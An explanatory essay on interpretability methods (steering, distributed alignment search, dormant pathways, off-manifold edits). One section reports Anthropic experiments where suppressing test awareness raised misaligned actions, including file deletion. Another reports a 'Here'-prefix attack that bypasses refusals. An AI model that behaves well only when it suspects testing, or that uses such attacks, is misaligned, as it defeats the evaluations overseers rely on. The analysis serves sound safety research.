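The second search allowed longer prompts. The researchers placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, then measured the distance between the resulting activations and the steered ones. The distance was smallest with no examples. As they added more, it grew in the Llama model, even though that model often stopped refusing with 32 or 64 examples, and it grew slightly in the other models. They also showed the Llama model its own steered answer and told it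 to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

### Unreachable states and reachable behaviour

The copying test distinguishes reproducing the steered state, which no prompt does, from reproducing the behaviour, which a prompt may do. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate this with an attack that forces the model's answer to begin with the word "Here". They tried it on 572 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. Across six ordinary chat models, the success rate was between 4% and 56% with no attack, between 77% and nearly 100% with "Here", and at least 98% with steering. This measure overstates the attack's success, because an answer that starts with "Here" is unlikely to include a stock refusal but may still be useless. Even so, text alone could largely exploit the weakness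 that steering had revealed.

A seventh model, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that its developers had trained to withstand changes to its activations, gave a different result. Its success rate was 0% both normally and under the "Here" attack, but 91% under steering. The success rate under steering, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence about what users can get by typing. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks report the two kinds of attack separately. This seems right, because steering requires access to a model's weights, which users with only a chat window don't have.

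Requiring exact reachability in all causal experiments would exclude far more than steering. If different prompts never share an activation, the activation at the last token identifies the whole prompt. The earlier patch copies the vector for the landmark's name from a prompt about the Louvre into a prompt about the Colosseum. The last token's vector belongs only to the Colosseum prompt, and the copied vector belongs only to prompts that mention the Louvre. Each vector is natural, but no prompt produces both, so the combined state is unreachable. Most patches of a single component have the same problem. So does mean ablation, because there is no reason to expect an average over many prompts, like a steering vector, to match one of the scattered reachable points.

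The standard also ignores distance. The theorem applies equally to a steering vector multiplied by 10 and to the same vector multiplied by 0.001, although the second may change nothing that anyone could notice. Suppose that F is the part of the network after the edit, h̃ the edited state and h a reachable state nearby. If F never changes by more than L times the distance between two states, then

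|F(h̃) − F(h)| ≤ L·‖h̃ − h‖.

If the map from state to output has Lipschitz constant L = 2, two states 0.01 apart give outputs that differ by at most 0.02, and it hardly matters that only one of the states can be produced by a prompt. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to reachable ones. Their nearest-token test suggests that the gap is large enough to matter for the refusal vector, because the nearest prompt they found led to a refusal and the steered state did not. For a very small edit, or a patch between two nearly identical prompts, the gap could be too small to matter.

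If no prompt can produce an edited state, we therefore can't infer "some prompt makes the model do this" from "steering makes the model do this". But this doesn't refute a claim about what a component does when its input changes, such as the value of *a* in the previous section's pair of linked units, because that claim depends on how the later layers respond to the change.

### Steering away a model's awareness of being tested

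AI developers face this problem when they test models for safety. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, and it may behave better for that reason, so good test results may not carry over to real use. To investigate, developers subtract a vector associated with being tested from the model's activations and count how often the model misbehaves.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in 2025, describes such an experiment. (Mishra and colleagues cite its result as part of their motivation, but their reference list mistakenly points to an earlier card.) Some of the vectors came from sparse-autoencoder features, and others came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that the assistant is "undergoing testing" and one stating that it is talking with a user. Anthropic applied the vectors in three sets of scenarios designed to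 elicit bad behavior from the model.

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first set, every vector reduced how often the model mentioned testing, but most either raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or did not raise it at all. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

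The 8–9% is an average of the kind described earlier, over 100 prompts and a single edit. It estimates how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves on prompts like these after someone subtracts this vector at this strength. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, 9 cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 16%, and 0 in 100 with a true rate of up to almost 4%. Reporting the highest result from several vectors also tends to overstate the effect of the selected vector. A different strength might have given a different figure. Anthropic tuned the strength by trial and error to make the effects as visible as possible without badly degrading the model, and left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

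A safety team wants to know how often the model misbehaves in a real situation that gives no sign of being a test. The steered rate doesn't estimate this. A real situation produces its own activations throughout the network, whereas the steered state is that of an artificial scenario minus one vector, and by Mishra and colleagues' theorem it almost surely matches no prompt. The steered rate could be lower than the real rate, because the vector may remove only part of whatever restrains the model, or higher, because some of the misbehaviour may come from damage caused by steering.

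Anthropic tested whether damage to the model could explain the misaligned actions by steering with ten random features of the same size. These reduced mentions of testing less than the original steering did and produced no misaligned actions, so steering at that size isn't enough by itself to cause them. This control can't exclude a more specific kind of damage. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have impaired the model's reasoning. It also acknowledges that a vector could mix awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

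Anthropic also looked at the model's behaviour without steering. It had an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often, respond ten times to each of the 100 prompts. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the activity of four awareness features predicted which ones were misaligned, but only a little better than chance. These states all occurred naturally, so the objection doesn't apply to them, but the evidence is only correlational. Together with the steering results, it is modest evidence that these features help reduce misbehaviour in such scenarios, though it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in deployment.

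*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* describes a 2025 experiment that used the same approach. Other researchers trained a simple classifier on the hidden states from passages showing awareness of a test, then steered reasoning models both towards and away from that awareness. Steering both ways is a useful check because general damage to a model should not improve its behaviour in one direction and worsen it in the other.

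Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a later model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, steering against awareness made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less often than two older models did without steering. Because this compares an edited network with two unedited ones, it shows only that these particular edits didn't make the new model worse than the older ones, and other edits might have done so.

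Anthropic reported that 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness (recounted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score that high means a judge, using readings of the model's internal activity, connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% measures how common the state is, so it can't replace an experiment that removes that state. Rewriting the scenarios to contain fewer signs of a test would at least produce reachable states, although it would also change many other things.

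### When any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying only values that real inputs produce, one possible reply to the objection, allows almost any conclusion if it is the only rule. The paper studies a generalised form of distributed alignment search (DAS) that allows any reversible function φ, called an alignment map, in place of the rotation. After the edit, φ⁻¹ turns the coordinates back into an ordinary hidden state.

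Sutter and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough φ, any algorithm for a task can achieve a perfect score as an explanation of any network that meets five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, and different inputs must produce different states at every layer. At every layer, each possible output must have some hidden state that leads to it. The network must have enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer, and it must already solve the task.

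A case with two inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose that input A produces the hidden state h_A, input B produces h_B, and we choose φ(h_A) = (1, 1) and φ(h_B) = (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from B into A gives (2, 1). No input produces this combination, so the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which hidden state φ⁻¹ should assign to it. We can assign any unused hidden state for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap, whether "yes" or "no". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% in both cases, and the score reflects our choice of φ.

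The general proof does this for every possible combination. There are only countably many combinations but uncountably many hidden states for each output, so an unused state is always available. Although every copied coordinate comes from a real input, the proof by construction maps each new combination to a state that no input produces.

Requiring the edited states to lie close to natural ones would not fix this. If a natural state leads clearly to "yes", so do all states within some small distance of it, and almost all of those are unused. For an edit at a single layer, φ⁻¹ could therefore return only states very close to natural ones. The problem is that one can choose φ after seeing which outputs the algorithm requires.

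The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, at least on simple tasks. One experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as φ, IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. The scores from rotations followed the model's actual performance much more closely.

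A smaller experiment used the opening section's task with two pairs of shapes, but replaced the shapes with number vectors. Rotations gave lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the relevant variables are harder to find there. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their name-completion maps on names that had not appeared in training, IIA was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this failure. They also report that IIA for one algorithm in the shapes task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the flexible map's limited capacity.

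Most researchers already restrict φ to rotations, and Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction where there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lends some support by reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But it also cites small recurrent networks that have non-linear representations, along with disputed evidence from a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers who use only rotations could miss such variables, and their absence from the results would then look like evidence that everything is linear.

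One could also require each variable to have its own place in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all matching edits without showing where the network represents each variable. The construction by Sutter and colleagues is an extreme case. It gives every variable its own coordinate, but each coordinate encodes the entire input, so the variables are separate in name only.

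Linear maps can also give misleading results, even without this freedom. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, such maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for, and finds examples in experiments. In one grammatical task, a map more flexible than a rotation let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

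## The right output by the wrong route

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can mislead researchers even when they use an ordinary rotation and patch only one direction. The patch may change the output exactly as the hypothesis predicts, but through a part of the network that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a part a dormant pathway and describe the result as an interpretability illusion. Their critics accept that such patches exist but deny that they are illusory.

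### Combining two directions that do nothing alone

Patching along a direction can change the output only if the two inputs differ along that direction and later layers respond to a change along it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from separate sources. The first can come from a causally disconnected direction d, which may vary with the input but has no effect on the output at any value. The second can come from a dormant direction m. Copying m's value from another input in the dataset almost never changes the output noticeably, but some other value would. Dormancy depends on the dataset, so a direction that is dormant on one task may be active on another.

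Let d and m be perpendicular and of length 1, and suppose that a researcher patches along v = (d + m)/√2 from a source activation a into a target activation b. If a and b don't differ along m, the patch adds

[v·(a − b)]v = ½[d·(a − b)](d + m)

to b. Later layers ignore the part along d. But the patch has also moved the state along m, by an amount that depends on how much the two inputs differ along d. An equal mixture is the most effective. With v = cos α·d + sin α·m, the movement along m is proportional to cos α·sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

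Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. An input x produces the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ is disconnected because the output formula doesn't contain it, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0. h₃ appears to carry the signal. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

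| What the patch copies | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 2·2 + 1 = 5 |

In the last row, the source and target differ by 4/√2 along the patched direction. Multiplying this difference by (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 2, 0), which the patch adds to (1, 0, 1). The output rises to 5 through h₂, while h₃ stays at 1.

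Both ways of getting 5 would give a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both also leave the manifold, which in this network is the line of states with h₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₃. The state (1, 0, 5) is √8 ≈ 2.83 from that line, and (3, 2, 1) is √6 ≈ 2.45 from it. If distance is the measure, the patch that works through the dormant unit produces the more natural state.

### Two directions in GPT-2

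Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must answer "Mary" after a sentence that mentions John twice. According to Kevin Wang and colleagues' analysis, four heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They write this position signal into the residual stream, and name mover heads in later layers use it to attend to the other name. MLP layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

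Each patch copied activations between two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John went to the store" and "John and Mary went to the store". The correct answer is Mary in both cases. But if the patch transfers the position signal, the name movers should attend to the wrong name, and the model should move towards John. The score is

1 − (logit difference after the patch)/(logit difference before the patch),

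averaged over prompts. A score of 0% means no change. At 100% the preference for Mary has disappeared, and above 100% the model prefers John.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among the 3,072 neurons of the MLP layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in training.

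They then split each direction into a null-space part and a row-space part. The MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the layer's output. These directions span the matrix's null space, and the row space consists of the directions perpendicular to all of them. The null-space part is certainly disconnected, so if the patch relies on it to activate something dormant, patching along the row-space part alone should do much less. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later head, so for the second DAS direction Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that the three main name movers read as a stand-in for the row space.

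| What the patch copied | Score | Answers that changed to John |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

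The conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) prints the same scores under a caption that reverses the scale, with higher values for less successful patches and 100% for no change. That caption must be a mistake, because patching the null-space part of the MLP direction can't change anything, and its score is 0%. The longer 2023 version has the correct caption.

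Patching the MLP direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for Mary, although copying the entire MLP activation, which contains that direction, slightly strengthens the preference. Patching only the direction's null-space part has no effect, but leaving that part out removes most of the effect. In the residual stream, patching the whole state, the DAS direction or its row-space part has similar effects. Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP layer writes along the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The patch made this output depend strongly on the order of the names, which barely affects it in ordinary runs.

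Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the layer represents the order of the names in more than one dimension. When they repeated the experiment with 100-dimensional subspaces, the score in the MLP layer rose to 62%. They then split every direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace containing all of these parts, which scored only 17%. This larger patch copies the null-space and row-space values separately, so a difference in the null-space values can no longer change the row-space values. In the residual stream, the same enlargement changed the score only slightly, from 190% to 200%.

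Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on an MLP layer with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They added only the change that the patch caused in this layer's output to the real layer's output. The resulting direction had an even larger effect than the one found in the trained layer. Such a direction apparently exists because of where the layer is in the network, regardless of what it has learned. The position signal passes through the residual stream, so the neurons vary with it, and the output matrix can write in almost any direction. They therefore expect to find such a direction in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They showed this for only two tasks, and Liu and Chen have since investigated how often successful patches use hidden pathways.

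The second task was factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a patch made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part or patched the whole MLP activation. They connect this to ROME, which changes a stored fact through a small, permanent edit to an MLP layer's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, they closely imitated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction, and the imitation failed without that direction's null-space part. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues see nothing wrong with using a dormant pathway to edit a model, since the aim is to change it, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

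### A fact about geometry

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common but regard them as discoveries about how networks represent information. (Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises.) Their main argument is geometrical. Inputs make a layer's activations vary in certain directions, and the next weights map certain directions, their null space, to zero. Training doesn't force these two sets of directions to be perpendicular, so even a good direction will usually have a null-space part, and removing it may weaken the patch.

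They demonstrate this with h₃ in the copying network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1), and the row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). The runs on 5 and 1 differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with this part is 0.8. Patching along the part without rescaling it to unit length adds 0.8·(0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16), which raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. The patch keeps 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject h₃.

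The suspect direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, does better on the same calculation. Its row-space part is about (0, 0.57, 0.28), and patching along that part raises the output to 2.6, preserving 40% of the effect.

However, Makelov and colleagues rescaled each part to length 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote and expect it to increase the loss, but it removes the loss completely. With a single output, the row space is a line, so both row-space parts become the same vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along it gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.

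| Direction | Output after the full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 (40% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |

The test fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling. Without it, the suspect direction scores higher than h₃, and with it, both pass. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the test is unreliable in general, but it doesn't show that the version used on GPT-2 rejects good directions. GPT-2's MLP layer also has 768 outputs instead of one, so two directions can have quite different row-space parts, which the test can measure.

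Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, whereas the model solves over 90% of the prompts, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They warn that a score based on logit differences can be large even when the model's output barely changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, the score is about 50% but the answer stays the same.

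That warning applies less to these prompts, where the average logit difference is about 3.3. Reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of Mary from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads in this circuit contribute to the answer, so patching a single component is unlikely to change many answers, but patching three components with effects of this size would.

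Their factual-recall experiment has a more serious weakness. As Wu and colleagues point out, it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. DAS only had to find a direction that produced one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model stores facts in general. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested on new names and a new template.

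### Where one component ends and another begins

The row-space test failed on the copying network because the calculation treated all three hidden units as one component. In GPT-2, the suspect direction lies within an MLP layer, while the signal bypasses that layer through the residual stream. We can imitate this by treating h₁ and h₂ as the MLP layer and h₃ as the route around it.

The output now depends only on h₂ from the MLP layer, so the row-space part of the suspect direction is h₂ alone. Since h₂ is 0 on both inputs, patching along it leaves the output at 1. Copying the whole layer gives (5, 0, 1), which also leaves the output at 1. Only patching along the mixed direction gives 5. For h₃, now a separate component, patching the direction, its row-space part or the whole component gives 5. These results are a cleaner form of the patterns that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP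 layer and residual stream.

The verdict therefore depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and show what happens to the copying network if one ignores the boundaries and describes the hidden state with three new axes:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, which varies with the input and affects the output
- (−1, 1, −2)/√6, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output
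- (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which is 0 on every input but would affect the output

In this description, the suspect direction carries the whole signal, and the supposedly genuine h₃ is a mixture of the other two axes, one disconnected and one dormant. Wu and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity by writing the network's calculation as x − x + x. When x = 1, replacing either positive term with 5 changes the output from 1 to 5, and nothing in the formula favors one over the other.

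This suggests another reading of the GPT-2 result. The MLP layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal but have opposite effects, which cancel unless a patch changes only one of them. Grant and colleagues give an example with four hidden numbers and the output

h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1, exactly what the second input produces. Yet the network normally decides by h₃ and h₄, which the patch didn't touch. Neither h₁ nor h₂ is dormant here, since both vary with the input.

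Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a general rule that covers both readings. If a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. The copying network is linear, so the rule holds exactly. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 from 5 into 1 gives (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, a change of −4. Patching along the suspect direction gives a change of +4, so the two add up to zero, which is the effect of copying h₁ and h₂ together.

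By the same arithmetic, the rest of the MLP layer in GPT-2 contributes about −55%, since the direction scores 46.7% and the whole layer scores −8%. The DAS direction in the residual stream also scores higher than the whole state, 140.7% compared with 123.6%, so the rest of the residual stream contributes about −17%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual-stream direction faithful, so an effect larger than that of the whole doesn't by itself prove that there is a dormant pathway.

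Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to how researchers train DAS. The usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally offset. Across fourteen models, they trained DAS on the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. With the usual objective, the learned direction had a far larger effect than replacing the input did. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, the learned direction's effect came close to that target. A DAS direction that moves the output further is therefore not necessarily a better account of how the network works.

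Makelov and colleagues consider cancelling subspaces less likely than a dormant pathway. They doubt that strong signals often cancel almost exactly, and they would be surprised if every MLP layer between two communicating heads were involved in the heads' task. Their best evidence is the layer with random weights, which can't have learned to represent the order of names but still provided an effective direction. They also defend using components as boundaries, arguing that attention heads and MLP layers tend to have different functions.

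The two readings have the same consequence for a natural-mechanism claim. If the pathway is dormant, the MLP layer doesn't pass on the position signal. If two subspaces cancel, each carries the signal, but the layer as a whole passes on almost none of it. In both cases, it would be wrong to conclude from the score of 46.7% that GPT-2 relies on this layer to determine which name the name movers select.

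Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because every earlier component that affects a position has to write to the residual stream there, and no signal at that position can bypass the patch. They also recommend checking more than the final output. To check the direction DAS found in the residual stream, they computed, without DAS, the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

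*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice about the residual stream and, as a further precaution, looks for subspaces that carry little information about one another instead of those with the largest patching effect. The theorem about boxes implies that patching one of several fully independent subspaces would not leave the manifold. The suspect direction in the copying network is far from independent, because its value determines the values along all the other directions. But h₃ isn't independent either, because it always equals h₁, so requiring independence would rule out both patches.

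### A difference of means that activates a silent unit

Makelov and colleagues' example uses only addition and multiplication. Thresholds give an edit another unusual route to the right answer, even when no optimiser chose the edit. Grant and colleagues show this with the toy network from the opening section, in which four numbers feed three units and the answer is class A if the units' sum is positive. The third unit is u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The table shows how the units respond to the natural states and to the two edited states produced by steering class B towards class A with the difference of means.

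| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A, [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B, [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First edited state, [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second edited state, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

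Both edits change the answer from B to A, so the vector has a perfect success rate. In the first edited state, the whole sum comes from u₃, which is 0 on every natural input. The edit raises u₃ above its threshold mainly because h₄ is now −0.5. Natural states never have a negative h₄, which u₃ subtracts. Grant and colleagues call such a unit a hidden pathway, their term for any unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active and influences behaviour after an edit.

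They conclude that the edit crosses the boundary between the classes only by activating an off-manifold circuit. In the table, this holds for the first edited state but not the second, where u₃ stays at 0 and the answer comes from u₁. There the three units have the values (0.25, 0, 0), exactly as they do for the natural input [1, 0, 1, 0]. The second edit therefore leaves the manifold at one layer and returns to a reachable state at the next, so later layers compute the same thing they would for that natural input. The same steering vector has worked by two routes, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

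Grant and colleagues support their conclusion by moving each edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which changes the answer from A. But both edited states move to the same point, the centre of class A, which the network assigns to class B. The second edit therefore loses its effect too, even though it never used the hidden pathway, so we can't use this test to tell which edits depended on u₃.

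### An edit that fails in another context

The first edited state gives the intended answer, so someone who cares only about the output might see no harm in it. Grant and colleagues extend the network to show how the harm can appear later. They add information from elsewhere in the input, summarised in one number c, and give the network a third possible answer, class C. The three classes now have the scores

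A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1

and the highest score wins, with ties going to the class listed first. On natural inputs u₃ is 0, so the score for C is c − 1, and the network answers C only if c is above 1.25. (For the natural state [0, 1, 1, 0], which has a higher score for A, c has to exceed 1.5.) In the first edited state, u₃ is 0.5. The scores for A and B are both 0.25, the score for C is c − 0.5, and the answer changes to C as soon as c exceeds 0.75.

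| Context | Natural A, [1, 0, 1, 0] | First edited state |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | A | A |
| c = 1 | A | C |
| c = 1.4 | C | C |

A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts with c below 0.75 would always see the right answer. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit gives an answer that no natural state of either class would give in the same context. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, where an edit appears to make no difference in some contexts but alters behaviour in others. They say only that the natural threshold for c is at least 1, but with their weights it is 1.25, so the edited network goes wrong over a wider range than their text suggests.

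The second edited state gives the three units the same values as the natural input [1, 0, 1, 0] does, so the network's answers match those for that input at every value of c. An experiment that kept c at 0 would not reveal the difference between the two edits.

Nobody can test a language model in every possible context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their edits move the state outside the null space of later layers, and that they repeat each edit in a range of contexts. In this network, repeating the first edit would expose it only if the contexts included values of c between 0.75 and 1.25, and a researcher who didn't know the weights would have no particular reason to test those values.

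## Testing whether leaving the manifold mattered

In the toy network of Grant and colleagues, the edited states [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] and [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] both gave the intended answer, but only the first did so through the silent unit u₃. Each state lies √0.75 ≈ 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so distance can't distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test whether the unnatural part of the state affected the output.

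### Changes that later layers ignore

Adding a vector from a weight matrix's null space to an activation leaves the matrix's output unchanged. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any part of a network. If ψ is a function, such as all the layers after the edit, and X is a set of activations, the behavioural null space is

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

Adding such a v to a natural state in X may move the state far off the manifold, but it doesn't change the output.

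The two-unit network from earlier has the output h₁ + 10·max(0, h₁ − h₂ − 1) and the natural states (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Adding (0, c) to any of these states does not change the output as long as c is at least −1. Raising h₂ by 1,000 therefore has no effect, but lowering it by 2 adds 10 to the output. The behavioural null space need not be a vector space, since here it contains (0, −1) but not (0, −2).

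The null space also depends on X. If X included the state (2, 1), which gives an output of 2, then (0, −1) would no longer belong to the null space, because adding it to that state would give (2, 0), with an output of 12.

An edit can leave every output unchanged and still make a claim about the intermediate steps wrong. In their conference slides, Grant and colleagues use a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the vector v = (1, 1), which the matrix maps to (0, 0). If h = (3, 1), adding v gives (4, 2). The first output is 3 − 1 = 2 before the edit and 4 − 2 = 2 after it, but the first coordinate now contributes 4 instead of 3. The edit therefore doesn't affect an account of what the whole multiplication does, but it would give the wrong numbers for what each coordinate contributes. Across several layers, an edit may likewise cause unusual activity in one layer that a later layer cancels.

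### Harm depends on the claim

A divergent state can be harmless even when the edit changes a variable that matters. Grant and colleagues describe a variable b that affects the output only through its sign and normally rises and falls with another variable, a. Suppose natural states include a = 1 with b = 2, and a = 5 with b = 10. Copying b from the first state into the second gives a = 5 with b = 2, a combination that may never occur naturally. The output stays the same because b is still positive. The divergence doesn't undermine the claim that the network uses the variables a and b, but it would mislead a researcher who claimed that the size of b makes no difference to any intermediate step.

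The slides contrast two claims a researcher might make after a successful edit: "we have found *a* computational pathway that does X" and "we have found *the* computational pathway that does X". In the toy network, the state with −0.5 supports the claim that u₃ is *a* pathway to class A, since raising u₃ produces that answer, but not that it is *the* pathway, because no natural input uses it. Liu and Chen likewise say that unnatural computation may be acceptable when the claim is only that a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour.

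Grant and colleagues conclude that no single list of harmless divergences can serve every purpose. If we loosen a claim to permit a divergence it used to exclude, the list for that claim has to grow. Sometimes a researcher even wants to edit within the null space, because the only direct way to test that a direction has no effect is to change the activation along it.

### Adding the divergence to other states

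Grant and colleagues propose a test, Algorithm 1, for researchers willing to treat changes in the behavioural null space as harmless and all others as harmful. The researcher first finds the natural states of the intended class that are closest to the edited state, then fits a flat patch through them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The difference between the edited state and its nearest point on this patch is the divergence v. The researcher then adds v to each state in an evaluation set and records how much the output changes. If the largest change is no more than a chosen tolerance, the algorithm labels v harmless.

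The toy network is small enough that we can do this test by hand. The two natural class-A states, [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0], define a line, and both edited states project to its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. The divergence is therefore −0.5 in the last number for one edit and +0.5 for the other. Adding each divergence to all four natural states gives the following results.

| Edited state | Uses u₃? | Largest change in the sum | Answers that change |
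|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | Yes | 0.5 | 0 of 4 |
| [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | No | 0.25 | 1 of 4 |

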